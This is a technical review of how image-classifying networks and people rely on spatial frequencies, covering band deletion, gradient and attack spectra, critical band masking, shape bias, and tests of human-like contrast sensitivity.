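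Giving the noise equal power in every octave is reasonable for photographs, which also have about the same energy in every octave, so the noise stays in proportion to the picture. But the results can't be compared directly with a heat map, which gives every wave the same power. If a network responds to only a few waves in each octave, equal octave power will make it look more sensitive to low frequencies than the heat map does. Reporting the power per coefficient as well as the total lets readers convert between the two.

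### Removing or scrambling a band

The most direct way to estimate how much an ordinary network relies on a frequency band is to remove that band from the test images and measure how far accuracy falls. The result depends on where the bands begin and end. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Abello, Hirata and Wang criticised earlier work for leaving this choice to the researcher. They divided the spectrum into rings that each held an equal share of a dataset's energy, with five rings for the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ten for ImageNet animals and a collection of faces, both resized to 160 pixels.

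Deleting the third or fourth ring did the most damage on CIFAR-10, and deleting the second or third did the most on SVHN. The lower rings generally mattered more on larger pictures. Three families of convolutional network produced similar curves, and network depth had little effect. Abello and colleagues found no clear evidence for or against a high-frequency bias. They thought "mid-frequency" was a better name for what they saw, and suspected that it depended more on the data than on the networks.

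They also divided each loss of accuracy by the mean squared change in the pixels. The middle and high frequencies had the highest ratios on all four datasets. But they define energy as a coefficient's magnitude rather than its square, the usual definition, so their equal-energy rings don't have equal squared energy. If magnitudes fall as 1/f, rings with equal sums of magnitudes all have the same width, and the outermost of ten has less than a sixth of the squared energy of the second. Deleting a ring changes the pixels in proportion to its squared energy, so the divisor shrinks towards high frequencies and the ratio grows. The ratio is useful for judging how small a pixel change an attacker would need to destroy information the network uses, but it doesn't show how much the network uses that information.

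Removing a frequency band can also give a different result from keeping only that band. If two bands contain the same label information, a network may lose no accuracy when either is removed and still do well with either one alone. This helps explain why Abello and colleagues found middle and high frequencies disproportionately important, while Lin and colleagues, who tested networks on isolated bands, concluded that networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. Running both tests on the same network would show how much label information the bands share.

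Some of the errors in both tests may come from unfamiliarity, as with Jo and Bengio's filtered pictures. *Fast Fourier Correlation is a Highly Efficient and Accurate Feature Attribution Algorithm* (2025) argues that deletion works better for frequencies than for pixels, because setting a pixel to zero adds a new signal instead of removing one. That is a fair point about pixels, but a photograph with an empty frequency band is also unusual. Training a second network on pictures filtered in the same way, as *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* does, removes the unfamiliarity but tests premise 1 instead of premise 2.

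Another option is to keep the band's energy and destroy its structure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, do this by scrambling phase. For each coefficient, with phase φ, they draw a random phase φ_r and compute

$$\phi'=\angle\big(M e^{i\phi}+(1-M)e^{i\phi_r}\big)$$

where ∠ means the angle of a complex number and M is a mask that varies with frequency. Where M = 1 the original phase survives, and where M = 0 the random phase replaces it. They then combine the new phases with the original amplitudes and turn the result back into pixels. The waves keep their strengths but no longer line up to form edges.

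Shao and colleagues used the method in training, replacing 30 or 50 percent of the pictures with versions scrambled outside a chosen band. They then attacked the networks on ordinary pictures. The perturbation spectra shifted towards the intact band, and more precisely than when the researchers filtered the training pictures instead of scrambling them.

Scrambling the arrangement of the waves in one frequency band of the test pictures would estimate how much a network relies on that arrangement. It would miss any reliance on the waves' amplitudes, which might be enough to identify a zebra. The scrambled waves also act as noise and may obscure the intact bands. A separate test that deletes the band can check for this. If scrambling lowers accuracy much more than deletion does, the added noise is the likely cause.

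### Reading gradients and attacks

A heat map needs a separate test for every cell. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, get all frequencies at once from the gradient, which lists how fast the network's error changes with each pixel. They prove that the Fourier transform of this gradient, scaled to preserve lengths, is the gradient with respect to the waves. They average the gradient over the colour channels, transform it and square the size of each coefficient to get its power P(u,v). The sensitivity at frequency k is the power in a ring of radius k, divided by the total without the zero-frequency coefficient:

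$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}P(u,v)}{\sum_{r(u,v)\geq 1}P(u,v)}$$

Here r(u,v) is the distance from the centre of the spectrum, rounded to a whole number. The final profile is an average over 1,000 pictures. It estimates relative sensitivity to very small changes, not the network's overall sensitivity. Averaging the colour channels first also cancels any pattern that raises the error by brightening red while darkening green.

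The sum over a ring causes a subtler problem, because larger rings contain more coefficients. Take noise with equal power at every coefficient of an N-by-N picture. Within the largest full ring, of radius N/2, the share of its power in the top octave is

$$\frac{\pi(N/2)^2-\pi(N/4)^2}{\pi(N/2)^2}=\frac{3}{4}$$

When sensitivity is summed over rings of the spectrum of an N×N image, rings at higher frequencies contain more coefficients, up to N/2. A network equally sensitive to every wave would therefore seem to prefer high frequencies. Beyond N/2, the sums fall because only diagonal patterns in the corners of the spectrum remain. Dividing each sum by the number of coefficients in its ring corrects for this. Alternatively, the curve for flat noise can be plotted alongside for comparison.

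Krishnamachari and colleagues report that ordinary networks are most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, middle frequencies on ImageNet and low frequencies on SVHN. These results sum sensitivity over rings of frequencies, and higher-frequency rings contain more waves, which may account for part of the rise on CIFAR-10. Ring size can't explain why SVHN differs from CIFAR-10, because images in both datasets are the same size, so the dataset also matters. On ImageNet, the sums peak at middle frequencies, where the rings are still growing, so sensitivity per wave must already be falling there.

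Perturbation spectra can also depend on whether researchers sum or average over rings of frequencies. To compute a spectrum, Yin and colleagues attack every test picture with PGD, subtract the original, take the Fourier transform of the difference and average the amplitudes over the successful attacks. They show the result as a two-dimensional map, which needs no rings. Shao and colleagues reduce it to a curve, which they call a reliance profile, although it doesn't measure how much accuracy depends on each band. They describe summing over rings in their results section but averaging in their methods section, which can give a very different curve. With sums, a perturbation with equal power at every frequency would have 75 percent of its power between 56 and 112 cycles per image and 19 percent between 28 and 56. Comparisons between networks are safer if researchers treat every network the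 same way.

The attack itself also shapes the spectrum, so Yin and colleagues warn that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not well defined. Suppose the gradient is a pure sine wave. A one-step attack with a limit on each pixel moves every pixel up or down by the full amount, which turns the sine wave into a square wave. The limit alone puts about 19 percent of the energy at three, five and higher odd multiples of the original frequency. A good check is to repeat the analysis with a limit on the total change instead. Shao and colleagues did this, also tried other attack strengths and a one-step attack, and found highly consistent profiles.

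To see whether the measures agree in real networks, Krishnamachari and colleagues added a penalty to training that pushed a network's gradient towards low, middle or high frequencies. Errors under added waves shifted to match, and so did the spectra of PGD attacks. When the researchers low-passed CIFAR-10 test pictures at radius r, accuracy was as follows:

| Network | Unfiltered | r = 11 | r = 7 | r = 5 |
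|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| Pushed towards low frequencies | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% |
| Pushed towards middle frequencies | 90.6% | 86.3% | 71.5% | 46.2% |
| Pushed towards high frequencies | 93.5% | 76.4% | 34.5% | 25.1% |

As expected, the filter least affected the network pushed towards low frequencies. But the network pushed towards high frequencies did better than the ordinary one at r = 7 and r = 5, even though the filter had removed most of the detail it was most sensitive to. On a 25-class subset of ImageNet, low-pass filtering at r = 20 cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 84.6 to 54.2 percent and an adversarially trained network's from 81.8 to 54.3 percent, although adversarially trained networks are most sensitive to low frequencies. In real networks too, sensitivity is therefore an unreliable guide to which frequencies they rely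 on.

### Filters, pixels and files

The shape of a filter can decide the result of an experiment. A sharp cutoff causes ringing, the ripples found in Jo and Bengio's low-passed pictures, while a gradual one lets through some of the frequencies it should block. In *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images*, Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020) briefly showed people filtered photographs of six kinds of scene. With a sharp cutoff, people recognised low-passed scenes better than high-passed ones. With a Gaussian filter, which falls off very gradually, the order reversed, presumably because coarse detail leaked into the high-passed pictures. With a Butterworth filter, a compromise between the two, there was no clear difference. They recommend the second-order version, which in low-pass form multiplies each amplitude by

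$$\frac{1}{1+(f/f_c)^4}$$

where f_c is the cutoff. Half the amplitude remains at the cutoff and about 6 percent one octave above it. A study of networks that uses a sharp filter should check that its main result survives with this one.

Contrast had an even larger effect. People identified 17.3 percent of scenes filtered to keep only detail above 6 cycles per degree, which is about chance. After Perfetto and colleagues equalised the contrast of the filtered pictures, the figure rose to 53.9 percent, against 52.3 percent for pictures with only the coarse content below 1 cycle per degree. Researchers comparing people and networks should therefore report whether they equalised contrast. Testing both versions is best, because the low-contrast one shows how well people can use the detail in a real photograph, and the equalised one shows how well they could use it if it were easier to see.

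Adding a pattern to a picture can push pixels outside the range from 0 to 1. Clipping them back weakens the pattern and adds other frequencies, so the test no longer isolates one frequency. Subramanian and colleagues avoided this by reducing the pictures to 20 percent of their original contrast before adding noise. But low-contrast pictures differ from those the networks were trained on. Without the standard rescaling of inputs, only 20 of their 76 networks were right more than half the time, even with no noise. Any such experiment therefore needs a noise-free baseline. If clipping is unavoidable, the researcher can compute the spectrum of the difference between the clipped picture and the original to see which frequencies were actually added.

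Compressing the test images can change the measured result. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a network on ImageNet pictures with strong random noise. It was 57 percent accurate when they added the noise in memory, but 10 percent accurate on the published ImageNet-C files, which contain the same kind of noise after JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Researchers can avoid the problem by adding the noise in memory or saving the noisy images without compression.

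Resizing also changes an image's spectrum. Shrinking an image removes fine detail or causes aliasing, and enlarging it leaves the highest frequencies almost empty. Cropping lowers a pattern's frequency in cycles per image, because the smaller piece contains fewer cycles. The safest approach is therefore to measure the spectrum of the exact pixel values that enter the network.

Results from small pictures may not carry over to large ones. When Krishnamachari and colleagues applied a low-pass filter that kept about a third of the frequency range along each row, their ordinary network lost 7 points on the ImageNet subset (r = 37) and 76 points on CIFAR-10 (r = 5). But the two datasets also have different classes, and Abello and colleagues' comparison of 32-pixel and 160-pixel pictures has the same weakness. A proper test would be to train networks on the same photographs at several sizes and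 report each cutoff both in cycles per image and as a fraction of the highest frequency available.

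## The frequency band people use to recognise objects

Comparing networks with people requires a measure that works for both. The CSF covers only detection. Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, point out that recognition demands more because the observer must put what they see into one of many learned categories. People often detect things they can't identify. Pelli, Palomares and Majaj (2004), in *Crowding is unlike ordinary masking*, describe how a letter at the edge of vision becomes much harder to identify when other letters are nearby, although the reader can still see that something is there.

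The difference bears on premise 4, because a filter shaped like the CSF may not keep the frequencies people use for recognition.

### From masked tones to masked letters

Critical band masking is the standard way to find the frequencies an observer uses. Subramanian and colleagues trace it to Harvey Fletcher's work on hearing, published in 1940. Noise makes a tone harder to hear only if it passes through the same filter in the ear as the tone. An experimenter can therefore add noise at one frequency after another, measure how much harder each makes the tone to hear, and work out the shape of the filter.

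In 1994, Solomon and Pelli applied the same reasoning to vision by asking people to identify letters in noise. People used the same filter to identify letters as to detect gratings, so they concluded that people recognise letters of a given size through a single channel. Later papers give different widths for this channel. Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002), in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, put the 1994 result at about 2 octaves, while Subramanian and colleagues put it at one octave. In 2002, Majaj and colleagues reported 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves across several alphabets, fonts and sizes.

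The position of the channel depends on the size of the letter, but less than one might expect. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* describes masking experiments with letters from 0.07 to 10 degrees in size. The researchers expected the channel's frequency to rise in proportion to the letter's line frequency, which is the average number of lines a ruler would cross, divided by the letter's size. It rose only as the 2/3 power. For a letter of size s, line frequency is proportional to 1/s, so the channel's centre in cycles per degree and in cycles per letter follows

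$$f_{\text{degree}}\propto s^{-2/3},\qquad f_{\text{letter}}=s\,f_{\text{degree}}\propto s^{1/3}$$

When a letter becomes eight times as large, people use detail that is twice as fine relative to the letter. The frequency band they use is therefore not fixed in cycles per degree, as it would be if the eye alone determined it, or in cycles per letter, as it would be if the letter alone did.

### Fourteen people and 76 networks

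Photographs contain objects of many sizes, so Subramanian and colleagues expected people to use a wider frequency band for photographs than for letters. In 2023 they had 14 people, recruited online, and 76 trained networks sort ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck.

The researchers converted 1,100 photographs to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20 percent. They left some without noise and added noise to the rest in one of seven octave-wide frequency bands, with a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People chose one of 16 categories by clicking a button, with no time limit. Each network's answer was the category whose ImageNet classes had the highest average probability.

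For each band, they then found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50 percent. They scored a band 4 if noise of 0.02 was enough, 3 for 0.04, 2 for 0.08, 1 for 0.16, and 0 if even the strongest noise was not enough. A drop of one point therefore means that the observer could tolerate twice as much noise. Finally, they fitted a Gaussian, or bell curve, to the seven scores:

$$f(x)=A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

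Here x is the number of octaves above 1.75 cycles per image, A is the height of the curve, μ is its centre and σ is its spread. The channel's centre frequency is 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image. Its bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height, which is 2σ√(ln 4) octaves.

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The network channels ranged in width from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98, for an adversarially trained convolutional network. The curves in the paper's supplement don't quite match that range. They imply that a different network had the narrowest channel and that the widest was nearly 9 octaves, which is more than the six octaves between the lowest and highest noise bands.

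Most of the networks' channels are centred at or below the centre of the human channel, whereas a simple high-frequency account predicts that they would be above it. According to the supplement, the channel of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, is centred at 39.3 cycles per image, compared with 39.6 for people. But its channel runs from about 10 cycles per image to beyond 112, the highest frequency a row of pixels can represent. Noise above or below the human band disturbs the network but leaves people almost unaffected.

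People can clearly see the coarse noise, which at the highest strength has a standard deviation of about a third of the picture's average brightness. They can still name the object, so their advantage here can't come from failing to see the noise. A filter that copied the CSF would let much of this noise through, because some of it lies near the peak of human sensitivity.

Critical band masking measures sensitivity to noise, so a wide channel doesn't prove that a network gets information about the label from all those frequencies. Giving the noise equal power in every octave affects the shape of every curve, but it can't explain why people and networks differ, because both received the same noise.

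### How wide the human channel is

The 1.00-octave width is less precise than it looks. Each band can get only one of five scores, so even ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers, got identical curves. The human curve is at half its height at 28 and 56 cycles per image and almost zero at 14 and 112, so its width depends on two of the seven bands. A curve through the same two points with a peak of 3 instead of 4 would fit nearly as well and be about 1.3 octaves wide. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted a curve to each person separately and averaged the results, they got 1.43 ± 0.54 octaves.

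Another weakness was that participants used their own screens at whatever distance they chose, so the result can't be converted into cycles per degree. They also had unlimited time, which might have let them compensate for noise in ways that a network, which processes each picture once, cannot.

*Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes* (Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replicated the finding with brief viewing and controlled image size. Seven people saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each, at sizes of 3, 6 and 12 degrees. The channel was still narrow, and its centre followed the same 2/3 power law as for letters. Its width was about 1.5 octaves, which is a better estimate than 1.

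The width of the band also depends on the picture's background. In *Influence of background on the spatial-frequency channel for object recognition*, Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli (2024) suspected that people use frequency to separate an object from its surroundings. When they removed the backgrounds, the median width rose from 1 to roughly 1.5 octaves, so the band is narrow at least partly because people have to pick the object out of a scene.

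The centre of the channel is less certain than its width. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 19 cycles per image, half the 2023 figure. Picture size is unlikely to explain the difference. The 2026 pictures were about 10.6 degrees across, and under the 2/3 law, doubling the cycles per image would require pictures about nine times as wide, or more than 90 degrees.

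In the same experiment, the researchers also looked for the source of the narrow band in the brain. Ten people viewed noisy photographs in an MRI scanner, and the researchers tested how well a program could identify the scene from activity in each visual area. Noise in a band about 2 octaves wide disrupted identification in every area, from V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, to the ventral temporal cortex, much later in the pathway. But when shown noise alone, V1 responded to a band 2 octaves wide, while the ventral temporal cortex responded to one 5 octaves wide. The ventral temporal cortex therefore responds to noise at many frequencies where noise does little harm to recognition, so in the brain too, a response to a frequency doesn't imply that recognition depends on it.

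The researchers conclude that V1 sets the width of the channel and that later areas make recognition more tolerant of noise. Ozcelik, Subramanian and colleagues had earlier found a constant width of one octave across visual areas in *Revealing spatial-frequency channels in an ensemble encoding model of human fMRI*, but their finding came from a computer model that predicts brain activity, not from recordings from people.

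### How much wider the networks' channels are

Part of the gap may come from a general weakness against noise. Suppose an observer's scores in the seven bands are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1. This curve is 4 octaves wide at half its height. If the observer becomes four times as tolerant of noise at every frequency, each score falls by 2, with a minimum of 0, giving 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0. The curve is now 2 octaves wide, although the observer is no more selective about frequency.

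Judging by the fitted curves, ResNet-50 tolerated less than half as much noise as people did in the 28-cycle band. Lowering its whole curve to match the human curve in that band would reduce its width from 4.0 to about 2.9 octaves. By this rough estimate, general noise tolerance explains some of the difference in width, but the network's channel would still be about twice as wide as the better estimates of the human channel.

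Other networks use a band closer in width to the human 1.5 octaves. Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026), in *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, tested 18 networks on all thousand ImageNet classes and found an average width of around two octaves. That is below the whole range in the 2023 experiment, though the researchers describe it as consistent with the earlier work.

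Their main question was whether networks have wide channels because they use a wide range of information well. They compared the networks with ideal observers, programs that use the available information as well as possible. The ideal observers were most sensitive to noise at the lowest frequencies, and their sensitivity fell as 1/f. The networks had a band-pass curve, so they were missing useful coarse information. The networks' overall efficiency was about 0.00007, where 1 is perfect. A wide channel therefore doesn't show that a network uses all the information in a picture. Nor is a narrow channel the best choice for an observer with access to all the frequencies.

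Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 1,200 models in *VFA*, the largest extension of the 2023 experiment. They found that channels became narrower as models grew, and that models trained on ImageNet-22K, a larger collection with about 22,000 labels, had narrower channels than the rest. A version of BEiT-V2, a vision transformer whose training drew on a model of images and captions, matched the human curve, so neural networks need not have wide channels.

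Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues extrapolate that a model with about 31 billion parameters would reach their target bandwidth of one octave. The prediction is shaky because some much smaller models have already reached it, and the target is probably too low. Larger models may also tolerate more noise at every frequency, which would narrow the fitted curve without making them process images as people do. Subramanian and colleagues raise a related objection in their brain-scanning study, arguing that recent large models learn to suppress noise completely, whereas the human brain continues to represent it alongside the scene.

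### Shape bias and robustness

Subramanian and colleagues also asked whether a network's channel predicts its behaviour in other tests, including one of shape bias. This test used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. People choose the shape 99 percent of the time, while most of the 76 networks did so for only 10 to 20 percent of the pictures. Networks with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29 percent of the variance in shape bias between networks. Bandwidth, centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity (how little noise is needed to disrupt recognition at the channel's centre) together explained 51 percent.

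The correlation is substantial for such a simple description of a network, but the networks differ in many other ways. The strongly shape-biased ones were mostly transformers and convolutional networks scaled up in size and training data. Those choices could affect both shape bias and bandwidth without either one causing the other.

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 design but were trained differently. Networks that kept more of their accuracy on low-passed pictures tended to have a higher shape bias, with a correlation of 0.66. One clear exception was a network trained on pictures with altered textures, which had a shape bias of 0.81 and kept 56 percent of its accuracy on low-passed pictures, while the ordinary network had a shape bias of only 0.21 and kept 63 percent. Greater use of coarse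 detail is therefore not enough to make a network classify by shape.

The evidence on adversarial robustness is weaker still. Across all 76 networks, bandwidth didn't predict accuracy under attack. The attack was severe, allowing each pixel to change by about 25 of its 255 brightness steps. Most networks without adversarial training did so badly that their accuracy varied little. Among the adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had wider channels, further from the human width.

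Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust, because people have narrow channels and are robust, and networks with narrower channels have a more human-like shape bias. But people differ from networks in too many other ways for that comparison to isolate the effect of bandwidth, and adversarially trained networks are more robust despite having wider channels. The researchers acknowledge that they would need further experiments to show whether the relation is causal.

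Gavrikov and Keuper's version of the masking test adds to the doubt. They divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on the same low-contrast pictures without noise, so that a network with a poor baseline wouldn't appear sensitive to every frequency. They also tested on the full ImageNet validation set, with all thousand classes. This time, the adversarially trained networks had the narrowest channels, so whether robust networks have wider or narrower channels depends on how researchers run the test. The channel's centre frequency didn't correlate with any of their benchmarks. When Shao and colleagues trained networks to favour the human band, adversarial robustness fell.

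Bandwidth may be more useful for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar pictures in general. Across the models that Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues tested, it had a correlation of −0.4 with average accuracy on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches and silhouettes, compared with 0.13 for shape bias. Bandwidth therefore accounted for 16 percent of the variance in accuracy. Twelve of the 17 sets contain pictures with noise, blur or similar damage, so a test of noise tolerance should predict accuracy on them to some extent.

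### Adding noise or removing a band

Critical band masking shows which frequencies people use when the whole picture is available, but not which ones they could manage with. *Higher contrast requirements for recognizing low pass–filtered letters* (Kwon and Legge, 2013) cites experiments in which people identified 80 percent of letters from only the frequencies below 0.9 cycles per letter, well below the best frequency for the task. That resolution is equivalent to a grid of about two by two samples. If each sample could only be black or white, the grid could show at most 16 patterns, too few for the 26 letters of the alphabet, so people must also use shades of grey.

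People can use other bands too. Oruc and Landy, in *Letter identification*, note that every frequency band contains information that distinguishes letters, and that people use it with roughly equal efficiency when they see one band at a time (they cite two studies, including Parish and Sperling, 1991). Yet noise in one narrow band disrupts recognition of unfiltered letters, so people apparently don't ignore the noisy band and switch to a clean one, as a fully flexible observer would.

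Young and Smithson report in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions on the channel* that, in Majaj and colleagues' experiments, the channel's tuning varied with the filter applied to the letters. People therefore seem to adapt more readily to missing frequencies than to noisy ones. Chung and colleagues asked whether the letter results require narrow channels. A preferred band could also arise because some frequencies distinguish letters well and the eye is sensitive to them.

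Noise may also change the process it is used to measure. In their introduction to a collection of research on visual noise, Allard, Faubert and Pelli describe a dispute over whether people process images differently when noise is present. If they do, the narrow channel may partly be a response to the noise, and people could use a wider range of frequencies for pictures without it.

For photographs, the obvious next experiment is to test the same people and networks with each frequency band removed in turn, as well as masked. Subramanian and colleagues left that comparison for future work.

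## Whether networks develop human-like contrast sensitivity

The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) describes which patterns people can detect at all, a more basic limit than the recognition channel, which concerns naming objects. Premise 4 depends on the assumption that networks lack this limit. If a network had already learned to filter its input as people do, adding a human-like filter would change little.

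According to Cai and colleagues, the human contrast sensitivity curve probably reflects the statistics of natural scenes if networks acquire it from training on photographs, and more likely reflects the optics and biology of the eye if they don't. If networks do acquire it, people and networks would share a filter, and something else would have to explain why they react differently to image detail.

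Some researchers have found that networks develop human-like contrast sensitivity, and others have found that they don't. Much of the disagreement comes from the readout, the rule used to decide from a network's internal numbers whether a pattern counts as visible. A person can press a button when they see a grating, but most networks have no output for this, so researchers have to choose a rule.

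### Networks that repair a blurred and noisy image

Some of the best evidence for a human-like curve comes from autoencoders, networks that return a picture of the same kind as the one they receive. Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2021), in *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*, added the blur of a human eye and the noise of its light-sensitive cells to ImageNet photographs, then trained small networks to recover the originals. To measure sensitivity, they passed gratings through the same blur and noise and compared the contrast that came out with the contrast that went in:

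$$\text{CSF}(f)=\frac{\sigma\big(N(Hb_f+n)\big)}{\sigma(b_f)}$$

Here b_f is a grating of frequency f, H is the blur, n is the noise, N is the network and σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values.

The curves had the main features of human vision. Sensitivity to brightness patterns was band-pass, while sensitivity to red-green and blue-yellow patterns was low-pass. Deeper networks repaired the photographs better, but their curves were less human:

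| Network | Error in the repaired photograph | Distance from the human CSFs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 13.1 | 24.4 |
| 2 layers | 10.8 | 24.5 |
| 4 layers | 9.1 | 28.5 |
| 6 layers | 8.5 | 33.1 |
| 8 layers | 8.7 | 31.6 |

A distance of 24.5 is about 11 percent of the highest human sensitivity. The linear network came closest, but unlike people, it can't adjust its response to a grating's contrast. Li and colleagues retrained a six-layer network 20 times, and its sensitivity to red-green patterns was flat and too low every time, so the poor match was not due to chance in one training run.

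This is weaker evidence for the influence of natural scenes because the formula includes a simulated eye. The eye's blur lowers the contrast of fine gratings before they reach the network, which accounts for some of the fall in sensitivity at high frequencies. When the researchers used unblurred gratings instead, the network's sensitivity matched people's less closely.

They also trained a two-layer network on the same photographs to correct only a change in the colour of the light. Its three curves were broad and similar, unlike human ones. In these experiments, therefore, producing a human-like curve required training the network to counteract the defects of an eye, as a theory from the 1990s had proposed for human vision. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained to do this, although cameras add some blur and noise of their own.

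### A classifier trained to compare contrast

Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, tested 240 networks that other researchers had trained for various tasks. They froze each network's weights and trained a linear classifier on its internal features to pick the higher-contrast of two natural photographs. They then gave the classifier pairs of pictures in which only one contained a grating. The network's threshold was the contrast the grating needed for the classifier to pick the right picture.

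This method also produced a band-pass curve for brightness and low-pass curves for colour. The curves matched human ones best in networks trained on low-level tasks such as removing noise, but similar curves appeared in networks trained to find edges or recognise objects. Akbarinia and colleagues conclude that useful processing of the natural world drives the shape of the curve.

Cai and colleagues object that a classifier trained to compare contrast biases the result. Photographs have most of their contrast in coarse patterns, so the classifier could learn to give little weight to features that respond to fine patterns, and some of the measured curve would come from the classifier. Repeating the procedure on raw pixels, or on a network with random weights, would show how much of the curve the classifier accounts for.

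*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general version of this objection. The retina already contains the information that the rest of the visual system uses, so an elaborate enough readout could solve a visual task from retinal signals alone. That wouldn't make the retina a good model of the brain. A linear classifier is much simpler than such a readout, but it can still choose among many features. Akbarinia and colleagues also found human-like curves at early layers in some networks and at middle or final layers in others, and a network with many layers has many chances for one of them to match the human curve.

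A trained detector may also approach the best performance the pictures allow rather than human performance. Reith and Wandell (2020) compared a convolutional network with an ideal observer, a calculation of the best possible performance. According to the paper's title, the network reached optimal sensitivity for detecting some patterns, but not all.

### Angles between feature vectors

Cai and colleagues avoided training a classifier. They tested 45 models, most of them encoders, which turn a picture into a long list of numbers called a feature vector. The encoders included DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled pictures, OpenCLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and the encoder that compresses pictures for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each received a plain grey picture and the same picture with a Gabor patch, a grating that fades out towards its edges. The difference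 between the two feature vectors, F_R for the plain picture and F_T for the test picture, is the angle between them:

$$S_{\text{ac}}=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{F_T\cdot F_R}{\lVert F_T\rVert\,\lVert F_R\rVert}\right)$$

A value of 0 means the vectors point the same way, and 1 means they point in opposite directions. Cai and colleagues also tried ordinary distances, but kept the angle because it agreed best with human data, so their choice favoured the networks. They modified the encoders to accept fractional pixel values, because the brightness steps in an ordinary image file are often larger than the human threshold.

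For an encoder with a human-like CSF, gratings at the human threshold should give about the same angle, whatever their frequency. To score this, the researchers took the thresholds at 20 frequencies from Ashraf and colleagues' model of human sensitivity. They multiplied each threshold by ten factors between 0.5 and 2, computed the angle for all 200 gratings, and calculated the rank correlation between the factors and the angles. The score is 1 if the angle depends only on how far a grating is above or below the human threshold.

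None of the encoders followed the human curve. DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion encoder were roughly band-pass, but the Stable Diffusion encoder lost far more sensitivity at low frequencies than people do. OpenCLIP and SAM-2, a model that outlines objects, responded erratically across frequencies.

The scores are easier to interpret next to two baselines in the paper's supplement. One is marked "No Encoder" and presumably compares the pixel values themselves. The other is ColorVideoVDP, a measure of image quality with an explicit model of human vision. The table also lists 43 trained encoders. For contrast matching, lower numbers are better:

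| Test | No encoder | Best encoder | ColorVideoVDP | Encoders that beat "No Encoder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a Gabor patch | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 9 of 43 |
| Detecting noise | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 17 of 43 |
| Gabor patch on a grating | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 17 of 43 |
| Gabor patch on noise | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 24 of 43 |
| Matching contrast (error) | 0.266 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 1 of 43 |

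Raw pixels have no preferred frequency, but they score 0.47 on Gabor patches because the angle still grows with contrast at each frequency. Most of the encoders trained on photographs score lower, so on this measure they match the human curve less well than unfiltered pixels do. However, ColorVideoVDP has human sensitivity built in and scores only 0.55, so the Gabor test is poor at separating human-like systems from others. The noise test separates them better, and fewer than half of the encoders beat raw pixels on that test too.

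### Patterns well above threshold

In contrast masking, a clearly visible pattern makes a fainter one harder to see, especially if the two have similar frequencies and directions. Cai and colleagues placed a Gabor patch on a grating or on noise and compared the encoders' results with published human thresholds. On these tests, the best encoders agreed closely with people. All eight versions of DINOv2 scored above 0.7 on both, and some versions of OpenCLIP did about as well, even though their responses to faint patterns on grey had been irregular.

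Cai and colleagues suggest that photographs are full of overlapping patterns but rarely contain a barely visible pattern on a plain background. Training would then shape how an encoder handles masking but put almost no constraint on how it responds to faint, isolated gratings. This is plausible, but as they acknowledge, their tests can't establish it.

Cai and colleagues also tested contrast constancy, the tendency of gratings with equal contrast, well above threshold, to look equally strong at all frequencies. Georgeson and Sullivan (1975) had asked people to adjust a grating until its contrast appeared to match that of another at 5 cycles per degree. For each encoder, Cai and colleagues found the contrast at which the representations of both gratings made equal angles with that of a plain field. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly reproduced the human matches, although both responded too weakly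 below 1 cycle per degree.

But contrast constancy needs no learning. For raw pixels and a grating of contrast c that fills the picture, ignoring the way displays encode brightness, the angle is

$$S_{\text{ac}}=\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The formula doesn't include frequency, so two gratings of equal contrast always match. People also perceive contrast this way, which is remarkable because their thresholds differ greatly across frequencies, but an encoder that didn't filter the image would do so automatically. The raw pixels have an error of 0.266, lower than all but one of the trained encoders. Agreement with people on contrast matching is therefore poor evidence of human-like processing, and the masking results are more informative.

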